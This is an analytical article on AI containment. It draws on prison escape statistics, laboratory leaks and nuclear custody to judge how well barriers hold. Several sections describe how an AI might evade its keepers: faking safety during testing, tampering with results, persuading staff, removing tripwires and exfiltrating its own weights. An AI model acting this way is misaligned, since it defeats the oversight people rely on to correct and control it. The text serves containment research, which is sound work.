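# Lessons for AI containment from prisons, biocontainment laboratories and nuclear custody

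## What AI containment borrows from prisons, laboratories and nuclear sites

AI containment, or AI boxing, is the practice of restricting what an artificial intelligence system can reach and affect, to prevent it from doing harm beyond those limits, whatever its goals are. A keeper, the person or organisation responsible for holding something dangerous, may run the system on a computer with no network connection, limit the questions people ask it, or watch it and switch it off when it misbehaves. Containment matters most for systems whose goals the keeper does not trust.

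People who work on AI containment often draw on older kinds of custody. *The AI containment problem*, an essay by Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is subtitled "How to build an AI prison". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took the levels of its safety policy from laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) judged the safety policies of twelve AI companies by practices adapted from nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries. AI containment has few cases of its own, so the decades of cases from prisons, laboratories and nuclear sites are an obvious place to look for evidence on how well barriers hold.

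### Why a developer would contain an AI

The first reason is testing. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy considered a team that has built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work about as well as a person. A prudent team would test the system before using it, but the test is itself risky because a system that capable might tamper with the results, copy itself elsewhere or persuade the staff to do something dangerous.

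Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, based that fear on the theory of "basic AI drives". It holds that an advanced system with almost any goal will also pursue intermediate goals, such as preserving itself and acquiring resources, because these help with nearly everything else. An unsafe system with such drives has a reason to look safe during testing. The argument was theoretical when they wrote, and they allowed that it might be false, but they suggested that it would still serve as an upper bound on the difficulty of the problem. They proposed containment as temporary protection while developers work on a lasting remedy, which would be a system that has learned human values or one that helps its makers find and correct its faults.

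The other reason is that people want to use the system. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposed a protocol that might delay harm from a superhuman system (one that greatly exceeds the best humans at planning, persuasion and technical work) while still letting people benefit from it. People can benefit only if something crosses the boundary. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) makes the same point, that a machine jailed completely in a virtual world would have little practical value. A team can erase a system after testing it, but a system in use keeps producing answers for as long as it is useful, and every answer that leaves the container could cause harm.

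Babcock and his co-authors use "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" interchangeably. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) reserves "confinement" for measures built into the AI system, such as a metal box that blocks its radio emissions, and uses "containment" to cover both these and measures in the rest of the world, such as enforcement. The wider sense suits a comparison with prisons, since much of what keeps prisoners in custody lies outside the wall, including police forces, border checks and members of the public who report fugitives.

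### The main forms of containment

**Physical isolation** is the simplest form. The keeper runs the system on hardware with no connection to other networks, which is called an air gap. Babcock and colleagues considered it insufficient. An air gap blocks the route to the internet, but it does not stop a system from falsifying its own test results, interfering with the monitoring equipment or altering the hardware so that some part of it persists after the test. Preventing those actions requires barriers inside the machine, usually a sandbox, which is a restricted environment for running or testing a program. A public database of software flaws listed critical vulnerabilities from the previous two years in every major sandboxing product the three researchers checked.

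**Limits on communication** have a longer history in computer science. In 1973 Butler Lampson described the "confinement problem" of letting a program work on private data without passing any of it to a third party. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) lists the rules that came out of this work. The strictest, total isolation, forbids the confined program to call any other program. A more permissive set allows such calls if every unreliable program it calls is also confined, the user determines what enters each channel, and a supervising system enforces the user's choices. The rules cover both legitimate channels and covert ones, which carry information although nobody designed them to.

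A capable AI system's output can influence the person who reads it, a difficulty that Lampson's customer did not face. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* therefore gives a formal definition of containment with two conditions. The machine must not leak classified information while computing, for example through a pattern in its internal steps. Its output must not leak any either, or lead someone to compromise the information later. A keeper could in principle check the first condition by examining the machine, but the second depends on how people will behave.

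Several proposals try to limit what an AI can do by restricting its output. An "oracle" AI, for example, only answers questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* rates such a system as strictly safer than an unrestricted AI but still not particularly safe, because it could manipulate its users, and they may come to depend on it. Yampolskiy classified levels of communication by how much information passes, with a category of "safe questions" for the keeper to ask. The Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* also lists periodically resetting the system's memory and running it in a simulated world, where it might reveal hostile intentions before it has access to the real one.

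**Monitoring with shutdown** is a safeguard in case the other barriers fail. A tripwire is a check that stops the system when it does something forbidden. Babcock and colleagues noted that a system in full control of its own hardware could remove its tripwires, so they proposed internal boundaries to prevent it from reaching the tripwires or learning their details. They also noted that an alarm might need to omit details of what triggered it, presumably because a full description could carry a message from the system to the staff.

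They recommended combining several different kinds of mechanism, so that a flaw in one would not compromise the others, and they sorted containers into light, medium and heavy grades. Heavier grades are less convenient to use. They warned that if a container gets in the way too much, a researcher might be tempted to break an essential part of it to finish the day's work.

### Three older kinds of custody

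The characteristic failure of a prison is escape. Releasing the wrong person by mistake is a different failure with different causes. In an escape, the adversary is the person being held, who can plan, study the building's routine, wait for a lapse, and bribe or befriend an officer. Allies outside may help. A barrier that has held for a year may fail once a prisoner works out how to pass it, and other prisoners may learn the method.

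A high-containment laboratory holds bacteria, viruses and toxins for research. Containment fails when a worker becomes infected or live material leaves the building. The usual cause is an accident, such as a needle slipping, a filter leaking, or someone sending out a sample they believe is dead. Pathogens do not plan or search for weak points, although a malicious worker can plan to carry a sample out. Accidents are serious because pathogens replicate. An amount too small to see can start an outbreak, and weighing what remains will not reveal the loss. Pathogens also mutate, so a stored organism may come to differ from the one the laboratory chose its precautions for.

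A nuclear site may hold plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a state or a group could use to make a bomb. The material does not plan or leave by itself, so every theft involves a person, either an outsider who breaks in or an insider who misuses authorised access, deliberately or because someone has tricked them. The adversary can also be the keeper's own government, because a state might secretly take material from its own civilian plants. International inspectors therefore check for diversion, the removal of nuclear material from its declared place or use. Because nuclear material does not reproduce, they can do this by material accounting, which compares measurements of what comes in, what goes out and what is in stock.

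An AI system could present all three problems at once. It may plan, as a prisoner does. People can copy its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever has them run it, and a system with enough access might copy them itself. A thief might also want the weights, as he might want plutonium. Stelling and colleagues define "containment measures" as security controls against both theft of a model and self-exfiltration, in which the model sends its own weights out. Unlike stealing plutonium, copying weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory shows nothing missing.

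### Matching the barrier to the danger

Prisons, biocontainment laboratories and nuclear sites all use a graded approach, with stronger barriers for more dangerous prisoners, pathogens and nuclear materials. They do not use the strongest barriers for everything because money and trained staff are scarce, and because strict security makes rehabilitation, research or power generation harder.

England and Wales place adult male prisoners in four security categories. Category A is for those whose escape would be highly dangerous to the public, the police or national security, and the prison service aims to make escape impossible for them. Category D is for those it can reasonably trust in open conditions. The service assigns a category by judging how much harm an escape would do and how likely the prisoner is to attempt one.

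Laboratories use biosafety levels 1 to 4, and each level adds to the precautions of the one below. The level depends on how severe a disease the organism causes, how it spreads, whether a vaccine or treatment exists, and what the laboratory plans to do with the organism.

The international rules on physical protection sort nuclear material into three categories by type and quantity. Category I covers two kilograms or more of unirradiated plutonium, and unirradiated uranium enriched to 20 per cent or above that contains five kilograms or more of uranium-235. Smaller amounts and less enriched uranium fall into Categories II and III. The categories roughly reflect how much work a thief would need to do to turn the material into a weapon.

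Staff at prisons, biocontainment laboratories and nuclear sites can usually judge how dangerous a prisoner, pathogen or material is before choosing how to contain it. Prison staff have court files, laboratory staff have the medical history of the disease, and nuclear staff can weigh and analyse the nuclear material. These judgements can be wrong, particularly for a new virus or a first-time prisoner, but they draw on experience of similar cases. Developers learn what a new AI system can do largely by testing it, so they have to contain it before anyone knows how strong the containment needs to be.

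*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) follows the logic of prisons by grading AI systems on their "escape potential". Conventional software is level 0 and needs only ordinary cybersecurity. A level 1 system may accidentally find unwanted ways to reach its goal, and a level 2 system intentionally tries to hack its environment. Both need close monitoring. A level 3 system has the ability and the drive to break through most containment, so the paper allows only limited use behind strong software, hardware and staff security.

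### AI Safety Levels, from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) introduced AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which the company described as "modeled loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. The table compares the two scales. Its right-hand column lists the measures for storing a model, not those for offering it to customers.

| Level | Biosafety level | AI Safety Level, 2023 version |
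|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill; good practice at an open bench | No risk of catastrophe, as with a chess program; no measures |
| 2 | Moderate hazard, such as *Staphylococcus aureus*; restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that creates droplets | Early signs of dangerous capabilities; security against opportunistic attackers |
| 3 | Serious or lethal disease that spreads through the air, such as tuberculosis; inward airflow and double doors | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy; security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat |
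| 4 | Often fatal disease, usually without vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus; air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets in an isolated zone | Left open, with a promise to define it before training ASL-3 models |

Anthropic borrowed the cumulative levels of biosafety and the principle that stronger barriers must be in place before anyone takes charge of something more dangerous. The company promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outpaced its containment measures. Anthropic itself acknowledged the analogy's main weakness, which is that the higher AI Safety Levels (ASLs) would cover systems nobody had yet built, whereas the highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens.

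The analogy is also loose because a biosafety laboratory mainly keeps an organism in, whereas most of the ASL-3 storage measures keep thieves out, as a nuclear store does. Anthropic's plans of October 2024, recorded on the history page of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, included requiring more than one person to approve access to model weights, much like the two-person rule at nuclear sites, and using decoy weights to expose intruders. The 2023 policy did cover escape by the model itself. A model would reach ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned that threshold into a checkpoint for further evaluation, having concluded that abilities at that level did not require ASL-3 protection.

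In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before reaching the one below, because it said capability thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels. It activated ASL-3 safeguards that May and rewrote the whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. In announcing the new version, 3.0, the company reported that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to establish that the risk was high. It added that the safeguards it had outlined for higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone.

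Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, keeps the term ASL for the protections on existing models and commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. For more capable systems, it replaces the fixed list of controls with a description of the safety argument a developer should be able to make. Anthropic has also narrowed its promise to pause. It now commits to delay in stated circumstances, chiefly when it has a clear lead or when its competitors have strong safety measures, but it remains free to pause in others.

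The change lets Anthropic respond to systems it could not have foreseen, but it gives up much of what makes a biosafety level useful to outsiders, who can check a laboratory's doors and airflow against a list. Stelling and colleagues had already found the industry's policies too vague to hold companies to, and they judged the measures against loss of control over an AI "vastly underdeveloped". On their 65 criteria, the median company scored 18 per cent and Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent. The scores are based on written commitments, so a company's practice may be better or worse than its score.

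AI developers have adopted the older fields' vocabulary, and some of their methods, more readily than they have reproduced the conditions in which those methods worked. For example, prison security categories rely on long experience of people, and nuclear inventories rely on the fact that nuclear material does not copy itself. How much AI developers can learn from the record of prisons, laboratories and nuclear sites therefore depends on which features of each kind of custody produced its successes and failures, and on whether AI systems share those features.

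## Escape statistics from prisons

Prison services count escapes every year, and some of their records go back decades. The totals depend heavily on what each service calls an escape. The prison service in England and Wales separates people who breach the wall of a closed prison from people who walk out of an open one. American surveys have often combined the two, and most of the people they counted had walked out.

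### What counts as an escape

The Ministry of Justice's *Guide to HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026) defines four ways a prisoner in England and Wales can be unlawfully at large. HMPPS is the prison and probation service. The table lists these definitions with the counts for the 12 months to March 2026, taken from the ministry's *HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026).

| Kind of exit | Definition | Cases | Still at large after 30 days |
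|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | Prisoner breaches the perimeter of a closed prison or gets away from escorting staff | 14 | 4 |
| Abscond | Prisoner leaves open conditions without overcoming a barrier or evading direct supervision | 78 | 30 |
| Failure to return | Prisoner on temporary release has not come back by midnight on the due date | 51 | 12 |
| Release in error | Service frees someone it should have kept, and nobody deliberately caused the mistake | 192 | Not given |

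An escape counts towards the annual total only if the prisoner stays free for at least 15 minutes or commits an offence before recapture. This rule suits a person on foot, who cannot get far in 15 minutes, but it would not suit software, because a program with a network connection can send data anywhere in that time.

Under the English rule, a prisoner who gets out by posing as someone else has also escaped. If staff release the wrong prisoner because two have the same name, and neither caused the confusion, it is a release in error. The difference is the prisoner's intent. An AI system that talked its keeper into opening the container would therefore have escaped, provided someone could establish that it had acted deliberately.

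All 14 escapes in the year to March 2026 happened while prisoners were under escort, 11 with private contractors and three with prison staff. Nobody broke out of a closed prison. The contractors made 589,420 journeys and had about one escape per 54,000 journeys.

Open prisons give some idea of how often prisoners leave when there is no wall. The abscond rate was highest among prisoners serving time mainly for theft, at 112 per 1,000 held in open prisons, although the prison service had judged them safe enough for open conditions.

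### The long fall in escape rates

Escapes in England and Wales have fallen by about 90 per cent since the mid-1990s. The Ministry of Justice's *Public protection* (2025) gives 131 escapes in 1996–97, 28 in 2005–06 and 12 in 2024–25. Absconds peaked at 1,301 in 2003–04 and fell to 57 in 2024–25, then rose to 78 the following year. There have been no more than four breakouts from inside closed prisons in any year since 2004–05.

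American escape rates have also fallen, though the size of the fall varies by source. *Prison Escapes and Killings Down*, published by Prison Legal News, reports that annual surveys of state prison systems by the trade magazine *Corrections Compendium* put the rate at 1.93 per cent of prisoners in 1984 and 0.78 per cent in 1991. US Bureau of Justice Statistics figures reported by Slate show a similar fall several years later, from about 1.8 per cent of state prisoners in 1993 to just over 0.5 per cent in 1998. The John Locke Foundation, a think tank, cites federal data from *Newsweek* showing 12.44 escapes per 1,000 prisoners in 1981, 3.49 in 1991 and 0.87 in 2001.

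Every series falls, so the decline is very likely real, but the series differ too much to establish its exact size. For 1991, the magazine's rate is more than twice the one *Newsweek* took from federal data. The Bureau's 1993 count of 14,305 people is well over double the magazine's 1991 count, probably because the Bureau included prisoners who were absent without leave.

Few of the American escapes were from secure prisons. Prison Legal News' *Prison Population Up, Escapes Down* reports 7,816 escapes in 1989, including 428 from medium or maximum security, and 7,244 in 1990, including 327 from medium or maximum security. In Washington state, 145 prisoners escaped in 1990. Eighty-seven of them walked away from work release, and one escaped from a medium or maximum security prison.

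Total escapes can also fall while escapes from higher security, which matter most, rise. Between 1990 and 1991 the national total fell by 1,451, but escapes from medium and maximum security rose from 327 to 399. One more prison system answered the survey in 1991, which may account for some of the increase.

Prison systems that reported a decrease in escapes in 1991 credited better classification of prisoners, more staff and training, and improved security equipment. The survey did not test these explanations. If classification was the main cause, the lesson for AI containment is limited, because moving risky prisoners out of low-security sites reduces walkaways without making any site harder to escape from.

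Culp (2005), in *Frequency and Characteristics of Prison Escapes in the United States*, combined national surveys for 1988 to 1998 with 88 newspaper accounts, because American officials kept no standard record of escapes. He estimated that 1.4 per cent of prisoners escaped each year and that about 3 per cent did so at some point in their sentence. Minimum-security facilities accounted for 88.5 per cent of the escapes. Rates varied widely between states. In 1990, Missouri reported no escapes and Oregon reported a rate of 7.7 per cent. The gap probably reflects how many prisoners each state placed on work release, and how it counted them, as much as how secure its prisons were.

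### Recent figures from Europe and North America

The Council of Europe publishes yearly prison statistics for its member states. In the latest edition of *SPACE I*, Aebi and Cocco (2026) report a median of 2.4 escapes per 10,000 prisoners in 2024, across 46 prison administrations. The median varies from year to year. It was 1.9 in 2022 (Council of Europe, *SPACE I 2023*) and 3.5 in 2023 (Council of Europe, *SPACE I 2024*, 2025).

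England and Wales had an average of 87,256 prisoners in 2024. The 12 escapes in the year to March 2025 therefore amount to roughly 1.4 per 10,000, well below the European median.

Aebi and Cocco place only two administrations close to that median, with 23 more than 25 per cent above it and 21 more than 25 per cent below it. Some of the low rates mean very little. San Marino is in the lowest group, but its prisoners spent a total of only 261 days in custody in 2024. Definitions also differ. Armenia counts incidents, including attempts, where other countries count people, and Estonia left out a prisoner who did not return to an open prison from leave. Aebi and Cocco warn that comparisons between countries are always problematic.

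Definitions make an even larger difference in the US federal system. In 2021 the Justice Department told Congress that there had been no escapes from secure federal prisons. That count excludes minimum-security prisons and camps, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Federal prison escapes an issue* notes. NTD's *Prison Break*, a version of the same story, reports 29 federal escapes in 18 months. Both figures can be correct, because the department's performance figures don't count leaving an unfenced camp, which is legally an escape.

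Few people escape from Canada's federal prisons. *Escapes from Federal Custody, 2017-2018 to 2020-2021* (McKendy, Biro and colleagues, 2023) examines each of the 56 people who escaped in those four years. Fifty had been in minimum security, three in medium and three in maximum. In 45 per cent of cases, staff had chosen a lower security level than the risk assessment recommended. That does not prove that the staff were wrong, because the paper does not give the same figure for prisoners who did not escape. The Correctional Service of Canada reported that between five and 11 people a year escaped over the next three years. In a later bulletin, it reported that 19 people escaped in 2024–25, most of them by walking away from minimum security.

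### Recapture

Most people who escape from prison end up back in custody. Jeff Mellow, a criminologist at John Jay College in New York, and his co-authors studied 503 escape incidents in the United States in 2009, involving 611 inmates and 398 facilities. More than 92 per cent of the inmates were back in custody by the time of the study, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. The older *Corrections Compendium* surveys found lower shares, 86 per cent in 1990 and 78 per cent in 1991.

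Escaped prisoners are often recaptured quickly. Thirty prisoners escaped from the premises of New York prisons between 2002 and 2013, and 60 per cent were back in custody within six hours. Only one stayed free for more than a day, and he was recaptured within three days. In Canada the median time at large was two and a half days. Absconders in England and Wales stay free longer, with 38 per cent still at large after 30 days in the latest year.

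A low escape rate and a high recapture rate together keep the harm from prison escapes small. A prison service can tolerate a modest number of escapes because the police will probably recapture the prisoners. An AI developer may not be able to rely on recapture, since finding one copy of a model does not remove the others.

### Releases in error

In the year to March 2026, the prison service in England and Wales released almost 14 people by mistake for every one who escaped. The ratio was higher the year before, when there were 312 mistaken releases, on the revised count, and 12 escapes.

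The government commissioned a review after HMP Chelmsford mistakenly freed a convicted sex offender in October 2025. *Independent Review into Releases in Error* (Owens, 2026) sorts the mistakes into four types: staff miscalculate a sentence, miss information such as a warrant or an email, record the wrong court outcome, or confuse one prisoner with another.

Releases by clerical error can outnumber breakouts partly because there are far more opportunities for them. Few prisoners try to break out, but nearly all eventually leave, and every departure requires a correct decision. The Howard League's *More people were recalled to prison than released* (2026) gives 12,278 releases in England and Wales between April and June 2026.

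The decisions are also difficult. Staff have to combine overlapping and consecutive sentences, then deduct time on remand or under curfew, and they often do this by hand. Courts, prisons, probation and police use computer systems that cannot exchange data, so staff retype information from one into another. Between March 2023 and November 2025, prison offices had to apply 20 changes in law and policy intended to relieve overcrowding.

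Walls and officers stand in the way of a prisoner who tries to escape, but the release procedure is meant to let prisoners out, so a mistaken release goes ahead unless somebody notices the error. Owens cites internal ministry data showing known errors in around 0.17 per cent of releases, or about one in 590. By comparison, about one escort journey in 54,000 ends in an escape.

A single mistake can free many people. In September 2024 the government began releasing some prisoners early, but excluded those jailed for breaching restraining orders. The exclusion did not cover people convicted under an older, repealed version of the offence, so prisons mistakenly released 38 of them, more than three times the number who escaped in that financial year. Every prison that applied the faulty rule correctly would have made the same error. This is close to what engineers call a common-cause failure,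 in which one weakness defeats several barriers at once.

AI developers also loosen containment on purpose whenever they connect a system to a new tool or release it to customers. The equivalent of a prisoner released in error would be a wrongly set permission, or an approval by someone who misread a test result. The prison figures suggest that developers should check those decisions at least as carefully as they test the barriers.

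#### Errors that nobody has noticed

Owens was alarmed to learn that the published count of releases in error is only a minimum, because staff often discover an error when the person comes back into custody for another reason. The Ministry of Justice's *Releases in Error from 1 April 2025 to 31 October 2025* (2025) reported 91 cases for those seven months. The monthly figures in its *Releases in Error from 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026* add up to 129 for the same period.

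At Owens's urging, officials checked a random sample of 386 releases that nobody had previously flagged. They found two more prisoners freed early by mistake, one by two days and the other by five, and 14 held for too long. The ministry concluded that the overall error rate was probably below 1 per cent. Owens disagreed, partly because the sample was small and did not focus on complicated cases, where errors are most likely.

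The ministry does not publish an official rate of mistaken releases because, according to its guide, the release totals cover only sentenced prisoners, while mistaken releases can also include prisoners on remand.

### What a record with no escapes can prove

Some prisons have no recorded escapes, but their true escape rate may still be above zero. The strength of the evidence for a low rate depends on the time at risk, which is the number of prisoners multiplied by the years each was held. For example, 400 prisoners held for one year make 400 prisoner-years.

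Suppose that each prisoner has the same small chance *r* of escaping in a year and that escapes are independent. The probability of no escapes in *n* prisoner-years is then (1 − *r*)^*n*, or approximately e^(−*rn*). This probability falls to 5 per cent when *rn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, there would have been less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no escapes. Statisticians therefore treat 3/*n* as the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate.

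ADX Florence in Colorado, the highest-security federal prison in the United States, opened in 1994 and holds more than 400 men, according to KRDO, a local television station. If it has held 400 people for 30 years and none has escaped, that makes 12,000 prisoner-years, and the upper bound is 3/12,000, or 2.5 escapes per 10,000 prisoners a year.

The bound is slightly higher than the European median of 2.4, which covers ordinary prisons. Thirty years without an escape would therefore not be enough, on the count alone, to show that the supermax is more secure than a typical European prison system. There are good reasons to think it is, but they come from its design and routine. A single escape would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or four per 10,000.

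The same arithmetic supports Owens on releases in error. When a sample of *n* releases contains two errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 6.3/*n*, so two errors in 386 releases are compatible with a rate of undetected errors as high as 1.6 per cent.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that 30,000 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, ran at once on its main internal platform. If an agent running for a year were equivalent to a prisoner held for a year, the supermax bound would allow up to 7.5 escapes a year (30,000 × 2.5/10,000), though the true number could be zero. Lowering that bound to one escape a year would take 90,000 prisoner-years without an escape, or 225 years for a prison holding 400 people.

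A whole country accumulates prisoner-years much faster. England and Wales hold about 87,000 prisoners, and none of them broke out of a closed prison in the year to March 2026. That year alone gives an upper bound of about 0.34 escapes per 10,000 prisoner-years, or one escape a year among 30,000 prisoners. The comparison is generous, though, because it uses a year with no breakouts, leaves out escapes by prisoners under escort, and includes people in open prisons, who can leave without officially escaping.

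The weakest part of the analogy is the assumption that escapes are independent. When one prisoner finds a gap in the fence, the others usually stay where they are. Agents that run on the same platform may be copies of the same model, so a gap that one can find and use is probably open to all. In that case, 30,000 agents running for a year without incident count as fewer than 30,000 separate tests of the container, and perhaps only a few.

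### Attempts, deterrence and skill

The number of escapes is the number of prisoners times the share who try to escape times the share of attempts that succeed. Official counts usually give only the number of escapes. If one prisoner in 100 tries each year and one attempt in 100 succeeds, the annual escape rate is one per 10,000. If every prisoner tried and the same share of attempts succeeded, the rate would be 100 per 10,000. A low escape rate alone therefore does not show whether the barriers are strong or few prisoners try to escape.

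Data on failed attempts would help to separate the two, but McKendy and colleagues excluded them, and none of the four English categories covers them. Deterrence would show in the attempts that prisoners considered and gave up, which no service could count. Prisoners do have reason to be deterred. In Canada, for example, staff moved nearly everyone they recaptured to a higher security level, and 70 per cent of escapers faced charges for escaping or being unlawfully at large.

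Many prisoners who escape seem not to have weighed the consequences. The Correctional Service of Canada found that 62 per cent of escapers on fixed sentences were within a year of their statutory release date. Mellow and his co-authors found that escapes often followed bad news, such as a parole refusal, a transfer to higher security or a new charge. Many escapes were opportunistic, and those that were planned often had fairly simple plans. In the Canadian cases, only a small number of escapers showed signs of more advanced planning, such as tools or a driver waiting outside.

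Most recorded escapes are therefore little guide to how well a prison would hold an exceptional planner with outside help. Prisons may hold few such people, or they may hold many and prevent their escape, and studies of prisoners who got out cannot distinguish the two. The most relevant English figure is that only two prisoners in Category A, the highest security category, have escaped in 29 years. But this figure does not separate violent men with no plan from organised criminals with money and friends outside.

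## Reported leaks and infections from high-security laboratories

Pathogens do not plan escapes as prisoners do, so laboratory accidents show how often barriers fail when nothing is trying to get past them. Failures are also harder to notice in a laboratory than in a prison, because officers can count prisoners every evening, while laboratory staff may learn that a pathogen has got out only when somebody falls ill.

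### Published cases from 2000 to 2021

In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) collected public reports of infections caught through laboratory work and separately counted reports of pathogens escaping from laboratories. They searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for articles from January 2000 to September 2021, using phrases such as "laboratory accident" and "pathogen leak". They also searched a biosafety association's database of infections, a Belgian biosafety site and ProMED, an online service that reports disease outbreaks. They included articles in English, Chinese and German. Two researchers searched separately and a third checked the data. The infection count excludes people who were exposed to a pathogen but not infected.

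Of the 164 reports they found, 94 qualified. These describe 309 infected people and 51 pathogens, although more than half of the people appear in nine online reports. Eight people died: three from the meningitis bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis*, two from plague, and one each from *Salmonella*, Ebola virus and BSE ("mad cow disease"). Procedural errors, such as wearing the wrong protective equipment or sniffing a culture dish, led to 69 per cent of the infections. Needle injuries and spills each accounted for about 7 per cent. In another 13 per cent, the cause was unknown or not reported.

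Few of these infections involved the most dangerous pathogens. Regulators sort organisms into four risk groups, which correspond roughly to the four biosafety levels. Risk Group 2 accounted for 81 per cent of the infections and Risk Group 4 for only three cases. The largest outbreak was 109 cases of *Salmonella* linked to teaching and clinical laboratories across 38 US states. Blacksell and his co-authors suggest that strict rules limit how many people work with the most dangerous pathogens. The low number of infections with these pathogens may therefore reflect how few people worked with them as much as how well the barriers worked.

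The review lists 16 escapes. In four, the pathogen left its safety cabinet or other primary container but stayed behind the laboratory's outer barrier, and in the other 12 it got outside. Ten escapes followed procedural errors, and one, at Pirbright in England, followed an engineering failure. The reports gave no cause for the remaining five. The entries vary in quality. One of them, an American release of *Brucella* bacteria dated 2018, cites a newspaper article from 2015, so either the date or the reference is wrong.

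### From an exposure to an outbreak

A laboratory accident can expose someone to a pathogen without infecting them. Some exposures do infect a worker, and some infected workers start an outbreak outside the laboratory. Outbreaks are rare even though exposures are common, so figures for laboratory accidents mean little unless they count exposures, infections and outbreaks separately.

The laboratory infections with SARS, a severe respiratory disease that spread internationally in 2003, show how a pathogen can pass from one stage to the next. After the natural epidemic ended, researchers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught the virus at work. The Singapore researcher, infected in August 2003, had been working with samples of West Nile virus and would have had little reason to suspect SARS. A worker at a military institute in Taiwan became infected that December. The review records 84 exposures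 after the Singapore infection and 74 after the Taiwan one, but no further cases.

The Beijing infections of April 2004 did spread. *Tracking the Threat, 50 Years of Laboratory-Acquired Infections* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Rojas-Chinchilla et al., 2025) describes two initial cases that nobody detected in time to prevent nine more infections. Blacksell et al. list 747 exposures.

In each of the three cities, an infected worker could carry the SARS virus out through the door at the end of the day, so it did not have to get through a wall or an air filter. In this respect the infections resemble releases in error from prison more than breakouts, because the worker was authorised to leave and those in charge did not know about the infection.

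An outbreak can also begin without an infected worker. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and live *Brucella* bacteria became airborne. The review links 10,528 infections to the factory, 34 times as many as all the laboratory-acquired infections it lists. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues counted infections from a 50-year period, and the Lanzhou release accounts for about 88 per cent of them. Because one event can account for most of the infections, the average number per accident is a poor guide to how many the next accident will cause.

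### Why published reports understate the total

Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's policy paper *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (2023). *Unlocking the Hidden Contagions*, by Khan, Jawaid and Munir, attributes much of the underreporting to fear of reprisal, stigma and lawsuits. Other infections go unrecognised because the worker has no symptoms or has a common disease, such as tuberculosis, that they could have caught elsewhere.

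Canadian records allow a rough estimate of how many laboratory infections the published literature misses. Canadian laboratories need a licence to work with pathogens in Risk Group 2 or above, and the law requires them to report every exposure to the Public Health Agency of Canada. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) gives yearly totals since 2016, which include seven infections that the agency confirmed from 2016 to 2020. Blacksell and his co-authors found only three Canadian infections in published reports covering almost 22 years. If infections were about as frequent throughout that period, the published reports captured roughly one in ten.

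Accidents with the worst consequences are also more likely to be published. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* lists 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 80 per cent led to cases in the community. Many leaks probably became known only because people outside the laboratory fell ill, so this figure does not show how often leaks cause outbreaks.

### Mandatory reporting

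Canada's system also records the number of active licences, so an incident rate can be calculated. In 2024 the agency confirmed 71 exposure incidents affecting 132 people, among 1,052 active licences. That is 67.5 incidents per 1,000 licences, compared with an average of 55.5 over the previous eight years. The increase could be due to chance, or to laboratories becoming better at reporting. One person had a confirmed infection and two had suspected infections.

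The yearly totals from 2016 to 2024 add up to 14 confirmed infections in 8,904 licence-years, or 0.16 per cent a year. With so few infections, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.26 per cent, allowing for chance alone. Counting the 19 suspected infections as well would raise the estimate to 0.37 per cent.

The US Federal Select Agent Program regulates work with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants. Laboratories must report any theft, loss or release. A release means that a worker was exposed or that the agent got past the primary barriers, so the term includes incidents in which nothing escaped from the building. The programme received 273 reports of releases in 2024. Laboratories offered monitoring or treatment to 945 people, and none became ill. There were no thefts and nine losses. Staff recovered one of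 the lost items and attributed the other eight losses to faulty records.

Earlier US figures come from *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, a modelling study led by the epidemiologist Stefano Merler, and from the Federal Select Agent Program's report for 2023. The table lists them alongside the Canadian totals.

| Mandatory reports | Exposures or releases | Infections | Known spread to others |
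|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2016–2024 | 507 | 14 confirmed, 19 suspected | Not given |
| US select agents, 2004–2010 | 639 | 11 | None |
| US select agents, 2023 | 215 | 1 | None |
| US select agents, 2024 | 273 | 0 | None |

These records suggest that most exposures do not infect anyone and that most infected workers do not infect anyone else. In Canada, about one exposure incident in 36 involved a confirmed infection. The nine years of American data in the table include 1,127 releases and 12 infections, none of which is known to have spread to others.

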